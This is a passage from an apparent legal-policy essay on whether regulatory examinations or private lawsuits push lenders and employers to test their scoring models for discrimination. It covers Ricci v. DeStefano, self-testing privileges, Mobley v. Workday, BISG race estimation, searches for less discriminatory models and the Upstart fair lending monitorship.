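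The result on payouts counts against the view that a larger L produces more testing, but does not refute it. The largest payouts may come from the most stubborn firms, and a large payout might frighten other companies without improving the defendant. The finding on court orders fits the inspection view well, because an employer that must carry out a hiring plan while a monitor watches is under inspection, even if the inspection resulted from a lawsuit. Such orders are not the norm, however. According to Dobbin and Kalev, the changes that EEOC lawyers most often negotiate are a posted equal opportunity policy and training, neither of which does much for diversity.

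The best evidence that lawsuits can influence firms that have not been sued comes from supermarkets. The sociologist Sheryl Skaggs studied the industry from 1983 to 1998, and Kalev and Dobbin summarize her results. After a supermarket was sued, its competitors moved more women into management, but not more African Americans. Supermarkets that were sued promoted more women and Latinos, but only in federal court districts that Skaggs classed as progressive, and women's share fell again after a settlement or award. Rivals had reason to notice the suits. Supermarket News, a trade paper, called it the industry's "biggest wake-up call" when Lucky Stores agreed to pay $107.25 million over sex discrimination.

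This does show that the threat of lawsuits can work without an inspector. But a supermarket chain could see what Lucky had done and count the women managing its own stores, whereas an employer with a screening model has to test it to see the disparity. Most of the hiring vendors in the 2019 review also had 50 or fewer employees, and on the visibility theory, firms that small are among the least likely to improve after a suit. No examiner visits them either, so if the theory is right, existing law is unlikely to reach them.

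### Objections to relying on inspectors

Inspection depends on who is in power. The Reagan administration weakened contractor reviews within a few years, and the Clinton administration's attempt to revive them did not restore their effect. President Trump revoked the order that the reviews were based on in January 2025, and federal bank regulators began dropping disparate impact from their examinations later that year. Lawsuits depend less on who is in power, because private plaintiffs can bring them under any president. Frymer (2003) shows in *Acting When Elected Officials Won't* that federal courts played an important part in integrating American labour unions while elected officials largely failed to act. The courts did this partly by making resistant unions pay damages and the other side's legal fees.

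One reply is that the effects of good inspection can last after enforcement collapses, as those of the 1970s reviews did. Politics also affects courts, though more slowly. Presidents appoint the judges, and Congress and the Supreme Court can narrow the right to sue. Inspection and lawsuits can also be used together. Wright (2015), an economic historian, argues that Black Americans' economic gains after the Civil Rights Act depended on grassroots and legal activism together with enforcement by the executive branch and the courts.

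Industry may also capture the inspectors. Dobbin and Kalev describe a milder form of capture, in which regulators approve whatever firms are already doing. Human resources departments invented grievance procedures and anti-bias training, these spread, and officials then accepted them as compliance without evidence that they worked. Examiners could likewise come to accept a standard model-testing report that never leads to a different model. Judges have been just as willing to approve popular but ineffective programmes, so lawsuits have no clear advantage here. Still, unlike most examiners, a plaintiff's lawyer has a financial reason to attack a weak test. Examiners can partly compensate by analysing the lender's data themselves.

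The hardest objection to answer is that supervision is secret. Bank examination reports are confidential, so rejected applicants cannot use them and the public cannot tell whether the examiners did a good job. Other lenders learn from them only indirectly, for example through anonymized summaries the CFPB has published. Defenders reply that secrecy makes firms more willing to test. Federal law allows a bank to show its regulator a legally privileged document without losing the right to withhold it from plaintiffs, so keeping a bad result on file is less risky. Employers have no such examiner, so the first outsider to see a bad result from testing a hiring tool may be a lawyer for rejected applicants.

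## The case that fear of lawsuits discourages testing

On this view, the threat of lawsuits often changes what firms do for the worse. Firms avoid measuring disparities because the measurements could become evidence against them, and a cautious lawyer may advise an employer not to run the test at all. Firms also hesitate to repair a model because the repair might itself be illegal. Some spend money on procedures that look good in court instead of on a real test.

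### What a bad result costs

When rejected applicants sue, their lawyers will ask for any bias tests early in discovery. A bad result gives them a comparison between groups, which a rejected applicant almost never has. It also makes the firm look worse if it used the model anyway, because the firm has to explain that decision and can no longer say it did not know about the gap.

A firm can be liable for disparate impact even if it did not know about the disparity, but it may have to pay more if it did. Title VII allows damages beyond back pay only for intentional discrimination, and federal age discrimination law doubles back pay when the violation was wilful. Knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it, but a plaintiff's lawyer can present that knowledge as evidence of intent.

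Knowledge matters even more when the test reveals an alternative. Title VII makes an employer liable if it "refuses to adopt" a less discriminatory practice, a phrase that Black and colleagues quote in their 2024 article on the duty to search. It would be hard to accuse an employer of refusing a model it had never seen. Suppose the developers of Model A and Model B, from the hiring example, had written a memo showing that B closed more than half of the gap, and the employer had used A anyway. The memo would help a plaintiff prove that an alternative existed and that the employer turned it down.

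This risk can reverse the earlier calculation, in which a firm spent $200,000 on a test that cut its expected losses by $300,000. Suppose the test has a 30 percent chance of revealing a disparity that the firm will not fix, and that having this on file would add $500,000 to its expected loss. The benefit of testing is now

$300,000 − (0.30 × $500,000) = $150,000

and the test no longer pays, although the model is exactly as likely to discriminate as before. On these figures, the firm would test only if the chance of such a result were below 20 percent.

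The penalty applies only to a disparity that the firm leaves in place. If the firm can repair its model cheaply, a bad result does it little harm, and the record of the repair may help it in court. The penalty should also matter less before a model goes into use, because the disparity has not yet harmed anyone. An audit of a model that has already screened a million people documents harm that a repair cannot undo. Firms that fear creating evidence should therefore be more reluctant to audit systems already in use than to test new ones. But they must decide whether to test before they know what a repair would cost.

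People in the industry describe this reasoning. In the lending interviews, one lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. Another said that the lender often ran no statistical tests on models built from ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or related policy, mostly at technology companies. One manager said lawyers weighed the benefits of testing against the risk that the results would leak or get "scooped up in some sort of litigation."

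These accounts show that lawyers raise the objection, but not how often it stops a firm from testing. The lender that skipped some tests had other reasons too, including its view that regulators' expectations were unclear.

### Firms that do not collect the data

A firm that does not know its applicants' race cannot easily produce a test result that shows racial disparities. In *Awareness in Practice*, Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019) reviewed how US companies in credit, employment and health care handle demographic data. They argue that banks and employers are unlikely to collect or analyse more of it voluntarily, because doing so could expose them to new claims.

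In consumer lending, however, the law itself explains much of the gap. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex. For other loans, federal rules generally prohibit lenders from asking about either, according to *Fair Lending*, Williams's (2008) testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office. Regulators feared that lenders would use the answers to discriminate.

The Federal Reserve proposed in 1995 and again in 1998 to let lenders collect the data voluntarily. Lenders objected to the first proposal because it could raise costs and discourage minority applicants. Bogen and colleagues presume that lenders also worried about what the data would reveal. That seems a fair guess, because lenders who didn't want to collect the data could have chosen not to, unless they expected pressure to do so. The Federal Reserve decided in 2003 to keep the ban.

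Health insurers show that firms can overcome this fear without a mandate. Many at first believed that collecting data on race was illegal, and some admitted hesitating for fear of being accused of discrimination. After a 2003 Institute of Medicine report on racial disparities in care, insurers and other providers began a joint effort to collect the data anyway. They could use the data to improve treatment, a reason that most employers lack.

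Outside employment, health care and parts of finance, few of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed had direct access to data on race, and most did not try to test for racial bias. One said that every assessment led colleagues to ask, "Where's race?" Companies lacked the data partly because many followed European privacy rules even for American users, and some thought customers would react badly to being asked about race. Interviewees also cited fear of discrimination claims, mainly in industries where it was unclear which discrimination rules applied. They worried that finding a disparity without a plan to fix it would invite a lawsuit.

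By contrast, interviewees in hiring often had data on race and sex, because large employers already report their workforce by these categories to the government. They used it to check compliance with the four-fifths rule. If exposure to lawsuits were enough to stop firms from measuring, hiring teams should have been among the most reluctant to do so. Uncertainty about the legal standard may discourage testing more than liability itself does. But only five interviewees worked in hiring, and people who agree to discuss algorithmic fairness with researchers probably come from firms that are more interested in it than most.

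Lenders work around the missing data by estimating each applicant's race from surname and address. They use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which the CFPB described in a 2014 paper. Black and colleagues report that the method gave many lenders a tacitly approved way to test, but also a reason to avoid asking borrowers directly about their race. The estimates contain errors. The CFPB used the method to decide who should receive cheques after Ally Financial agreed to an $80 million settlement over the pricing of car loans, and Bogen and colleagues note that some cheques went to white borrowers.

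### *Ricci* and the fear of repairing a model

A firm that measures a disparity may still believe it cannot legally do much about it. This belief usually comes from a case about firefighters. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates (58 percent) passed, but only 6 of 19 Black candidates (32 percent) did, an impact ratio of 0.54. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

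The Supreme Court ruled for them, five votes to four, in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The majority held that an employer may discard results because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides the low pass rate among Black candidates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. The majority found strong evidence of neither.

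Firms concluded from this that they can be sued both for leaving a disparity alone and for correcting it. Black and colleagues report that many lenders interpret the ban on disparate treatment to mean that developers should not use protected characteristics at any point in building a model. To reduce disparity, lenders often rely mainly on removing one input at a time and retraining the model, a method that several interviewees considered outdated for complex models. Lenders also tend to separate the people who build models from those who test them for fairness.

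Many scholars think this reads too much into *Ricci*. New Haven changed the rules after specific people had studied for the exam and passed it. A developer who compares several models before using any of them takes nothing from anyone, because no applicant has a right to be scored by a particular model. The Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Using race to measure a finished model's results is also different from using race to score an applicant. The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the law allows many such uses, and Black and colleagues agree.

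I would be wrong to call the fear groundless, a lender's lawyer might reply, and there is something in that.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race, so some technical methods of equalizing outcomes are plainly unlawful in hiring. The Supreme Court also became more hostile to race-conscious decisions when it struck down race-based university admissions in 2023. A cautious firm has to predict how far judges will extend that ruling.

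Some lenders have found methods that their lawyers accept. An engineer at one lender told Black and colleagues that the firm trained many models without demographic data as an input and used that data only to measure each model's disparity and guide the search. The firm's legal and compliance staff approved this method. So the fear seems to restrict how lenders repair models more than whether they measure disparities. It can still discourage measurement indirectly, because a firm with fewer ways to repair a model is more likely to record a disparity that it will not fix. *Ricci* is also a reason to test early, since a change made before anyone has been scored looks least like what New Haven did.

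### Procedures that look compliant

Lawsuits can also fail to produce real testing if judges accept popular but unproven procedures as compliance, as they have with some human resources programmes. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, called such procedures symbolic structures. In *Working Law* (2016), she traces them to vague laws that forbid discrimination without specifying what an employer must do to avoid it.

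Lauren Edelman and her colleagues examined more than a thousand federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' compliance structures, such as complaint procedures. The Supreme Court made some of this deference official in 1998, when it allowed employers to defend against certain harassment claims partly by pointing to those procedures.

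A firm that expects deference has less reason to pay for a real test. Suppose a $20,000 review, mostly a policy and a checklist, would lower the chance of a $10 million suit from 5 percent to 3 percent. The expected saving is $200,000, for a net gain of $180,000. A real test costing $200,000 would lower the chance to 2 percent, saving an expected $300,000, for a net gain of only $100,000. The firm will choose the review, even if it doesn't change the model.

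Something similar happens in lending. An engineer and former regulator told Black and colleagues that many institutions want "a credible performance" of searching for less discriminatory models, and that this is very different from wanting to find one. But the performance was meant for the regulator, so this evidence is more about inspection than about lawsuits.

Judges may also defer less to a firm's compliance policies in algorithm cases than in the cases Edelman studied. In a disparate-impact case the plaintiff presents selection rates, which a policy manual does not change. The risk of too much deference is greater when the court asks whether the firm searched hard enough for a less discriminatory alternative, because extensive documentation may persuade a judge who cannot tell a good search from a poor one.

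### Whether firms can keep their tests secret

If firms avoid testing because plaintiffs might obtain the results, one remedy is to make the results privileged. Congress tried this for lenders in 1996. It created privileges for "self-tests" under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, and it told the Federal Reserve Board and HUD to write similar rules defining the term. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the current rule for credit, bars regulators and applicants from obtaining the results of a qualifying test or using them to prove a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

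Few tests of a model are likely to qualify for the protection. The test must be voluntary, so a mandate to test would remove it. The lender must design and use the test specifically to check compliance with the Act, and the test must produce information that the lender could not derive from its loan files. The standard example is sending fictitious applicants to a branch to see how loan officers treat them. The CFPB's commentary expressly excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files, and measuring a model's disparities on past applicants is that kind of analysis.

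A lender could perhaps qualify for the privilege by running invented applications through its model. This might reveal that the model treats two otherwise identical people differently, but it would reveal little about disparate impact, which depends on how real applicants differ. The privilege is much better suited to detecting a prejudiced loan officer than to testing a scoring model.

The privilege also applies only if the lender takes corrective action when the results show that a violation more likely than not occurred. The lender must find the cause and remedy the effects, and at a minimum it needs a plan and a way to demonstrate progress. It may have to offer credit or compensation to applicants whom the test identifies as victims. A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any of the results or uses them in its defence, and the privilege does not apply to suits brought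 only under state law. When the final rules came out, BankersOnline, a trade publication, concluded that the privilege offered limited protection and was very hard to qualify for.

Employers have no equivalent statute. Some have asked courts to recognize a "self-critical analysis" privilege for candid internal reviews, on the theory that liability discourages them. In *Banks v. Lockheed-Georgia* (1971), a federal court in Georgia protected parts of an employer's review of its equal opportunity efforts, but later courts have mostly declined to follow that decision. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies already have ample incentive to conduct them, above all the wish to avoid lawsuits.

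Attorney-client privilege has proved much stronger. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the applicants suing over Workday's screening software asked for its bias tests and for the group membership data used in its bias evaluations. Workday replied that the group membership data did not exist, and the judge accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In May 2026 the same judge ruled the tests privileged. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lists her reasons: Workday's lawyers had curated the data, the purpose was legal advice rather than business use, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator.

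The plaintiffs had argued that code written by data scientists does not become a legal communication just because a lawyer supervised the work. The judge answered that the lawyers' choices about which data to compile and how to analyse it could reveal their thinking, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a law firm that defends employers. She also rejected the argument that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet. The district judge upheld the ruling in June 2026, but it does not bind other courts.

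The plaintiffs could not easily run their own test either. The judge found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, but some customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. She did order Workday to hand over federally required reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools itself and the reports could show what it knew about disparities. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing.

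In the extended example, this protection need not be perfect to restore the incentive to test. The risk of a bad result costs the firm $150,000 if plaintiffs are certain to obtain the result. If the privilege holds more than a third of the time, that expected cost falls below $100,000, and the $200,000 test is once again worth running.

But keeping tests privileged restricts how a firm can use them. Workday limited access to its tests, including the code and results, to people who needed them for legal advice. Lawyers can still tell developers to change a model, but developers who cannot see the results will find it harder to know what to change. Testing also looks more like ordinary business the more a firm makes it a routine part of approving models, and Houston Harbaugh warns that routine compliance tests are less likely to be protected. The firm also risks losing the privilege if it cites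 a good result in its defence, even though being able to do so was one of the main reasons for testing.

By keeping test results from plaintiffs, a reliable privilege also removes a firm's $500,000 incentive to fix any disparity it finds. Workday kept its tests confidential without having to show that it had corrected anything. The lending privilege does require correction, but it covers a kind of test that model developers seldom need.

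## Credit: why lenders test their models

Lenders test their models for discrimination more routinely than employers, landlords or insurers do. The best evidence on how and why they do it comes from interviews that Black and colleagues published in June 2026. The 35 participants were 11 engineers, 10 vendors and other outsiders who work with lenders, seven lawyers, and seven current or former regulators, counted by main role. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a unit responsible for compliance. Nearly all of them believed they had to test models for discrimination, and their firms had set procedures for it.

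### How a lender tests a model

Lenders usually begin by rating each model's risk. Models that decide who gets a loan, or what interest rate they pay, get the most thorough review because they affect applicants directly. Models that affect customers less directly get a lighter review.

Reviewers remove close proxies for race or sex and ask whether each input has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. A former regulator said that lenders often keep a list of inputs graded green, yellow or red. Green inputs have a clear relationship to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and developers are not allowed to use red ones.

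For the riskiest models, the lender also compares outcomes between groups, normally after developers build the model and before it goes into use. Regulators have not specified a metric or a threshold, so practice varies. One lender checks its model's predictions against each group's past default rates. If Black borrowers have defaulted more often and the model predicts a gap of about the same size, the lender considers the model low risk.

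This is a good check of accuracy but a poor test for disparate impact. As the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax explains in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), a model can predict equally well for every group and still reject one of them much more often. Another model might predict about as well with a smaller gap in rejection rates.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

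Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which lenders use when they don't know an applicant's race, starts from census tables that give the share of people with each surname who belong to each racial group. It takes that share as a starting probability and updates it using the applicant's address:

P(group | surname, place) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose that 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 20 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 5 of every 100,000 white Americans. The weights are

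Black: 0.40 × 20 = 8
White: 0.60 × 5 = 3

and the probability that the applicant is Black is 8 ÷ 11, or 73 percent. When the lender calculates approval rates, it can count this person as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one.

The method assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. It also works better for some groups than for others. When Relman Colfax tested the online lender Upstart, it left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable. Lenders can estimate sex from first names but have no comparable method for disability.

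An engineer told Black and colleagues that firms mostly tested for race and sex, and had little interest in other legally protected characteristics, because testing for those two satisfied regulators. Missing data can't fully explain this, since lenders often have an applicant's date of birth. Borrowers can also sue over age discrimination. If the engineer is right, lenders were testing for what examiners asked about rather than for everything that could get them sued.

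### The search for a fairer model

A lender that finds a disparity may look for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). Most participants described "drop-one" analysis, which means removing one input at a time and retraining the model. This is manageable for a scorecard with 20 inputs but works badly for a machine-learning model with hundreds, because the remaining inputs usually contain much of the same information as the removed one. Upstart says its model has more than 1,500 inputs.

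A few firms do much more. Some build thousands of candidate models with different design choices and select the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the original. An engineer at one such firm said that it decided how many alternatives to try and searched until it reached that number. Another lender used an adversarial method, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and provides feedback to reduce them. An engineer there found this far more effective than dropping inputs. But a former regulator said that companies tend to go no further than dropping or changing inputs.

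Separating the people who build models from the people who test them makes the search harder. Usually only the testers see demographic data, and at some lenders the builders can't see the test results either. One engineer said the testers would tell the builders to change a model without showing them the analysis, so the builders had to guess what to change. This deeply frustrated several participants, and some had left their jobs over it.

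Lenders have begun to relax the separation. At some, the builders test the model for disparities themselves, but only after they have finished making it as accurate as they can. Another lender gives builders a tool that reports a model's disparity without revealing any applicant's race, but limits how often they can use it. The lender's lawyer worried that somebody who ran it 150 times would in effect be using the demographic data.

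### What staff said about exams and lawsuits

Black and colleagues conclude that examinations and regulators' expectations, rather than private litigation, were the main drivers of specific fair lending work. A lawyer at one lender said staff spent more time worrying about regulators "because we go through fair lending exams all the time." Regulators expected the firm to search for less discriminatory alternatives and document the search, so it did both. One vendor said firms do this work because they fear regulation, not out of kindness. Another vendor, who had seen no regular bias testing at insurers, thought insurers would not start unless somebody required it.

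Lawsuits still matter. The lawyer who worried more about exams also said that the firm would not review its models at all without legal risk. At another company, the fair lending team used settlements to win internal arguments. When regulators settled with another lender, the team would tell colleagues that their own programme was doing well but now had to improve.

This is the deterrence the first answer predicts, since a firm that nobody had sued was changing its behaviour because of a case against someone else. But the lawyer who described it was talking about enforcement actions, which public authorities bring. State attorneys general can bring them too, as Massachusetts did before its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest. So the study supports the claim that exams motivate lenders more than private suits do, but it does not show that exams would work without the threat of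 public suits.

The evidence for the ranking is also a little weaker than the conclusion suggests. Black and colleagues present the ranking as their participants' general view, but the quotations that directly compare exams with litigation all come from one lawyer. Nearly half of the participants were regulators or outside vendors. Regulators may overrate the effect of their own work, and vendors who sell compliance services have a reason to emphasize regulation. Lenders' staff have no obvious reason to exaggerate their examiners' influence, so their accounts deserve more weight.

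The researchers interviewed no state regulators and nobody from smaller financial institutions, and they warn that legal sensitivities may have led participants to give incomplete or flattering accounts. They collected their data before the CFPB removed disparate impact in 2026 from Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Lenders' actions are perhaps better evidence of their motives than their statements are. They test for the characteristics that examiners ask about, estimate race with a method the CFPB has published, and keep using old search methods until a regulator approves new ones. A firm that mainly feared plaintiffs would have less reason to wait for approval, because borrowers can sue even if a regulator has approved the method.

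### Why borrowers' class actions weakened

Lenders' staff may worry less about private suits partly because borrowers now find it harder to sue as a group. Before 2011, many mortgage lenders set a base interest rate from objective credit data and let brokers and loan officers add to it at their discretion. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more as a result, and some sued on behalf of everyone affected. They argued that the policy of allowing discretion had a disparate impact.

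These suits depended on combining many borrowers' claims. One borrower might have overpaid by a few thousand dollars, too little to pay for lawyers and statisticians, but a class of 100,000 such borrowers could claim hundreds of millions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not limit damages for actual losses, but it caps punitive damages at $10,000 for an individual and, for a class, at the lesser of $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth.

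*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* undermined the theory in June 2011. Lenders argued that loan officers, like Wal-Mart's managers, had made their own decisions, and courts mostly accepted this. In 2013, one federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Black and Hispanic borrowers could not sue Countrywide as a class. Another upheld a similar ruling against National City Bank's borrowers, even though the bank had already agreed to pay them $7.5 million.

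Public authorities, which do not have to certify a class, did much better than private plaintiffs. The Justice Department obtained $335 million from Countrywide in December 2011. Four months after the National City ruling, the CFPB and the Justice Department obtained $35 million for Black and Hispanic borrowers from PNC, which had taken over the bank. The private and public cases concerned much the same pricing practices, so who was suing mattered more than the strength of the evidence.

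*Dukes* was one of several causes. In April 2011, the Supreme Court ruled in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* that companies could enforce arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. Many consumer lenders use such clauses, although federal law forbids mandatory arbitration in home mortgages. A Federal Reserve rule that took effect the same month stopped lenders from paying brokers and loan officers more for making more expensive loans, which removed much of the incentive for the practice that borrowers had been suing over.

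*Dukes* is less of an obstacle to a class action over a scoring model, because the model applies one rule to everybody. But borrowers whose loan contracts have arbitration clauses might still have to bring their claims one by one.

This history offers a rough test of the first answer. If private suits were the main reason for testing, lenders should have tested less after 2011, but regulators and lenders paid more attention to LDA searches over the following decade. The CFPB opened a month after *Dukes*, so supervision was growing as private suits weakened. But nobody measured how much lenders tested before and after, and the trend could also have arisen because models became more complicated and needed more testing.

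### When the lender keeps the original model

A lender that tests its models does not have to use the fairest one it finds, because the business unit makes the final decision. A lawyer on one fair lending team did not think banks were expected to make unprofitable decisions to reduce a disparity.

Most of the conflict is over how much performance a lender should give up. Many lenders judge performance by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. If the best cutoff would reject 70 percent of future defaulters and 20 percent of everyone else, the KS is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. One vendor had met developers who would reject an alternative to such a model if its KS were 0.49. Another vendor had heard developers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a different accuracy measure was meaningful. A former regulator knew of several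 companies that accepted no loss of performance.

Other lenders are more flexible. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper comparing discrimination law with the law on unfair business practices, lists several tests that recur in the industry. Some lenders accept an alternative if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the original's, or within the original's margin of error. Some accept one that is less accurate than the current model but better than an earlier version the lender was content to use.

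The strictest lenders are not always consistent. A vendor pointed out that some let a model's performance decay by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it, yet reject an alternative model because of a smaller loss. A lender might reply that it tolerates decay because rebuilding a model is expensive, and that a model that starts out worse will also decay. This reply is reasonable when the loss is large, but much less convincing when the difference is in the sixth decimal place.

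The lender that often skipped statistical tests on models built from ordinary credit data was confident it could defend those models as common practice. Other lenders test their models, find a disparity and write a business justification memo for their regulator. The memo describes the model, its inputs and performance, the test results, and any alternatives the lender found, with its reasons for using or rejecting them. Participants said regulators had come to expect this kind of document.

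So exams seem better at getting lenders to test and keep records than at getting them to change their models. An examiner can easily see whether the memo exists, but it is much harder to judge whether the lender should have accepted a KS of 0.49, particularly when the regulator has never said what loss is acceptable. Black and colleagues don't report how often a fairer model replaced the original, which would be the most useful figure to have.

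### Whether a fairer model has to cost anything

A lender that refuses any loss of performance might say that no fairer model could meet its standard. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a way to check. They start from the two mistakes a lender can make, which are denying someone who would have repaid and approving someone who defaults. An alternative model counts only if it makes neither mistake more often than the original:

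FNR(alternative) ≤ FNR(original) and FPR(alternative) ≤ FPR(original)

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good borrowers whom the lender denies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters whom it approves. The method finds the model with the smallest disparity among those that meet both conditions.

Equal accuracy would not be enough, because the two mistakes have different costs. Suppose a lender earns $2,000 in interest on a $10,000 loan and loses the whole $10,000 if the borrower defaults. It should approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is at least

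10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 2,000) = 83 percent

A second model could be just as accurate overall but lose money by approving more defaulters and denying fewer good borrowers. The two conditions are so strict that Model B from the hiring example would fail both, since it passes over 26 good candidates and advances 16 unsuitable ones, compared with 25 and 15 for Model A.

With most search methods, a lender that finds no fairer model cannot tell whether none exists or the search missed it. Gillis and her co-authors solve this problem for linear models, which score applicants by adding up weighted inputs. Their method either finds a fairer model or proves that no linear model meets the conditions on the data used. A lender could show that proof to an examiner, and a plaintiff who obtained the lender's model and data could run the same search.

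When they applied the method to real consumer finance data, they found fairer alternatives across a range of lending tasks. So even a lender that won't accept worse performance may be causing a disparity it could avoid. They suggest this can happen inadvertently, for example when a lender uses a model in a different market or a later period than it was trained on, or builds it without data on protected groups.

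Even if a test proves that no model of a given type has a smaller disparity on the available data, a more complex model or better data might still reduce it. If the test does find a model with a smaller disparity, that result still needs to be checked on held-out data.

### The Upstart monitorship

Lenders rarely let outsiders observe their testing. Upstart did, which produced the most detailed public account of an LDA search on a working credit model. Its lending platform uses machine learning and unusual data, including where applicants went to college, to price consumer loans for banks and investors.

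Upstart was already testing its model before the monitor arrived. In 2017 the CFPB told Upstart in a no-action letter that it had no present intention of taking supervisory or enforcement action over the model's fair lending compliance. In return, Upstart agreed to a plan to test for discrimination and send the results to the agency. By 2019 those results showed no disparities that required further analysis under the plan.

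In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test of Upstart's online quote tool. The group requested quotes on a $30,000 loan for a hypothetical 24-year-old, changing the college between requests. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that about half of the price differences came from changes in its model and in the test applicant's credit report between requests.

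Five senators wrote to Upstart that month. In July the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, sent the company a letter alleging an unjustified disparate impact on Black borrowers. The model sorted colleges into eight tiers, mainly by the average test scores of incoming students, and more than 95 percent of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half. Upstart stopped using the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment for colleges that mostly serve one racial group. In December 2020 it agreed to let Relman Colfax monitor its model.

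No court had ruled against Upstart. The letter made a legal claim, so the possibility of a suit presumably helped bring about the agreement, but so did bad publicity and pressure from Congress. Upstart also went public two weeks later, and may have wanted to resolve the dispute first.

The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. But it did find that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at less than 90 percent of the rate for white applicants. The monitor had chosen that threshold, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. It then searched for alternative models by trying many combinations of inputs and adjusting the settings that control how the model learns.

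Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third report in the series, singles out two alternatives to Upstart's original model. To decide whether an alternative was accurate enough, the monitor looked at how much the original model's accuracy varied. Upstart tested each model on several portions of its data and averaged the errors, using a confidential measure. The monitor calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points and treated any alternative within 10 points of the original as accurate enough.

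| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the monitor's 10-point limit | Yes | No |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improves | Rises to at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same standard to future models, and Upstart refused.

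Upstart and the monitor disagreed partly about statistics. Suppose the original model's errors on five portions of data are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's error is five points higher on each. The original averages 500 with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 505 falls within the monitor's range. Upstart compared the two models portion by portion, and by that method the alternative is clearly worse because its error is higher on every portion. Upstart is right that such a model is less accurate, but the monitor argued that a business that accepts swings of 10 points in the original cannot easily claim that a consistent loss of five would defeat its purpose.

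The monitor had some evidence that the loss of accuracy would not matter in practice. It trained simplified versions of an original and an alternative model on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. This test was imperfect because the monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to drop. Model 2 also predicted default as well as Upstart's model did. Its extra error appeared only on the measure that combines default and early repayment.

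Upstart's best evidence was the estimated 3.6 percent fall in profit for the banks and investors that fund its loans, since they could take their money elsewhere. The monitor cautioned that this estimate assumes the original model's predictions are exactly right. But that model overpredicted default, so some of the people it would have turned away were better risks than the estimate implies.

The contract did not settle the matter. Upstart had agreed to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but the agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, required the monitor to look for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness," a phrase that can support either side. The law was also unclear, and the monitor conceded that a court might require an alternative to be just as accurate as the original.

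Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that a lender with such a strict rule would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing." In its experience, fairer models usually score a little worse on the chosen measure, because developers have tuned the original to do well on it. Gillis and her co-authors found fairer alternatives that scored no worse, but they searched among simple linear models, where the original may have had more room for improvement.

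Upstart accepted nearly everything else. It improved the disparity tests it ran before every model update and adopted the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed its own adversarial method for reducing disparities but, citing operating costs, planned to use it for that purpose only when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not check whether the method worked. When the monitorship ended in March 2024, Upstart was still deciding for itself how much accuracy a fairer model could lose.

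## Employment: testing where lawsuits are the main threat

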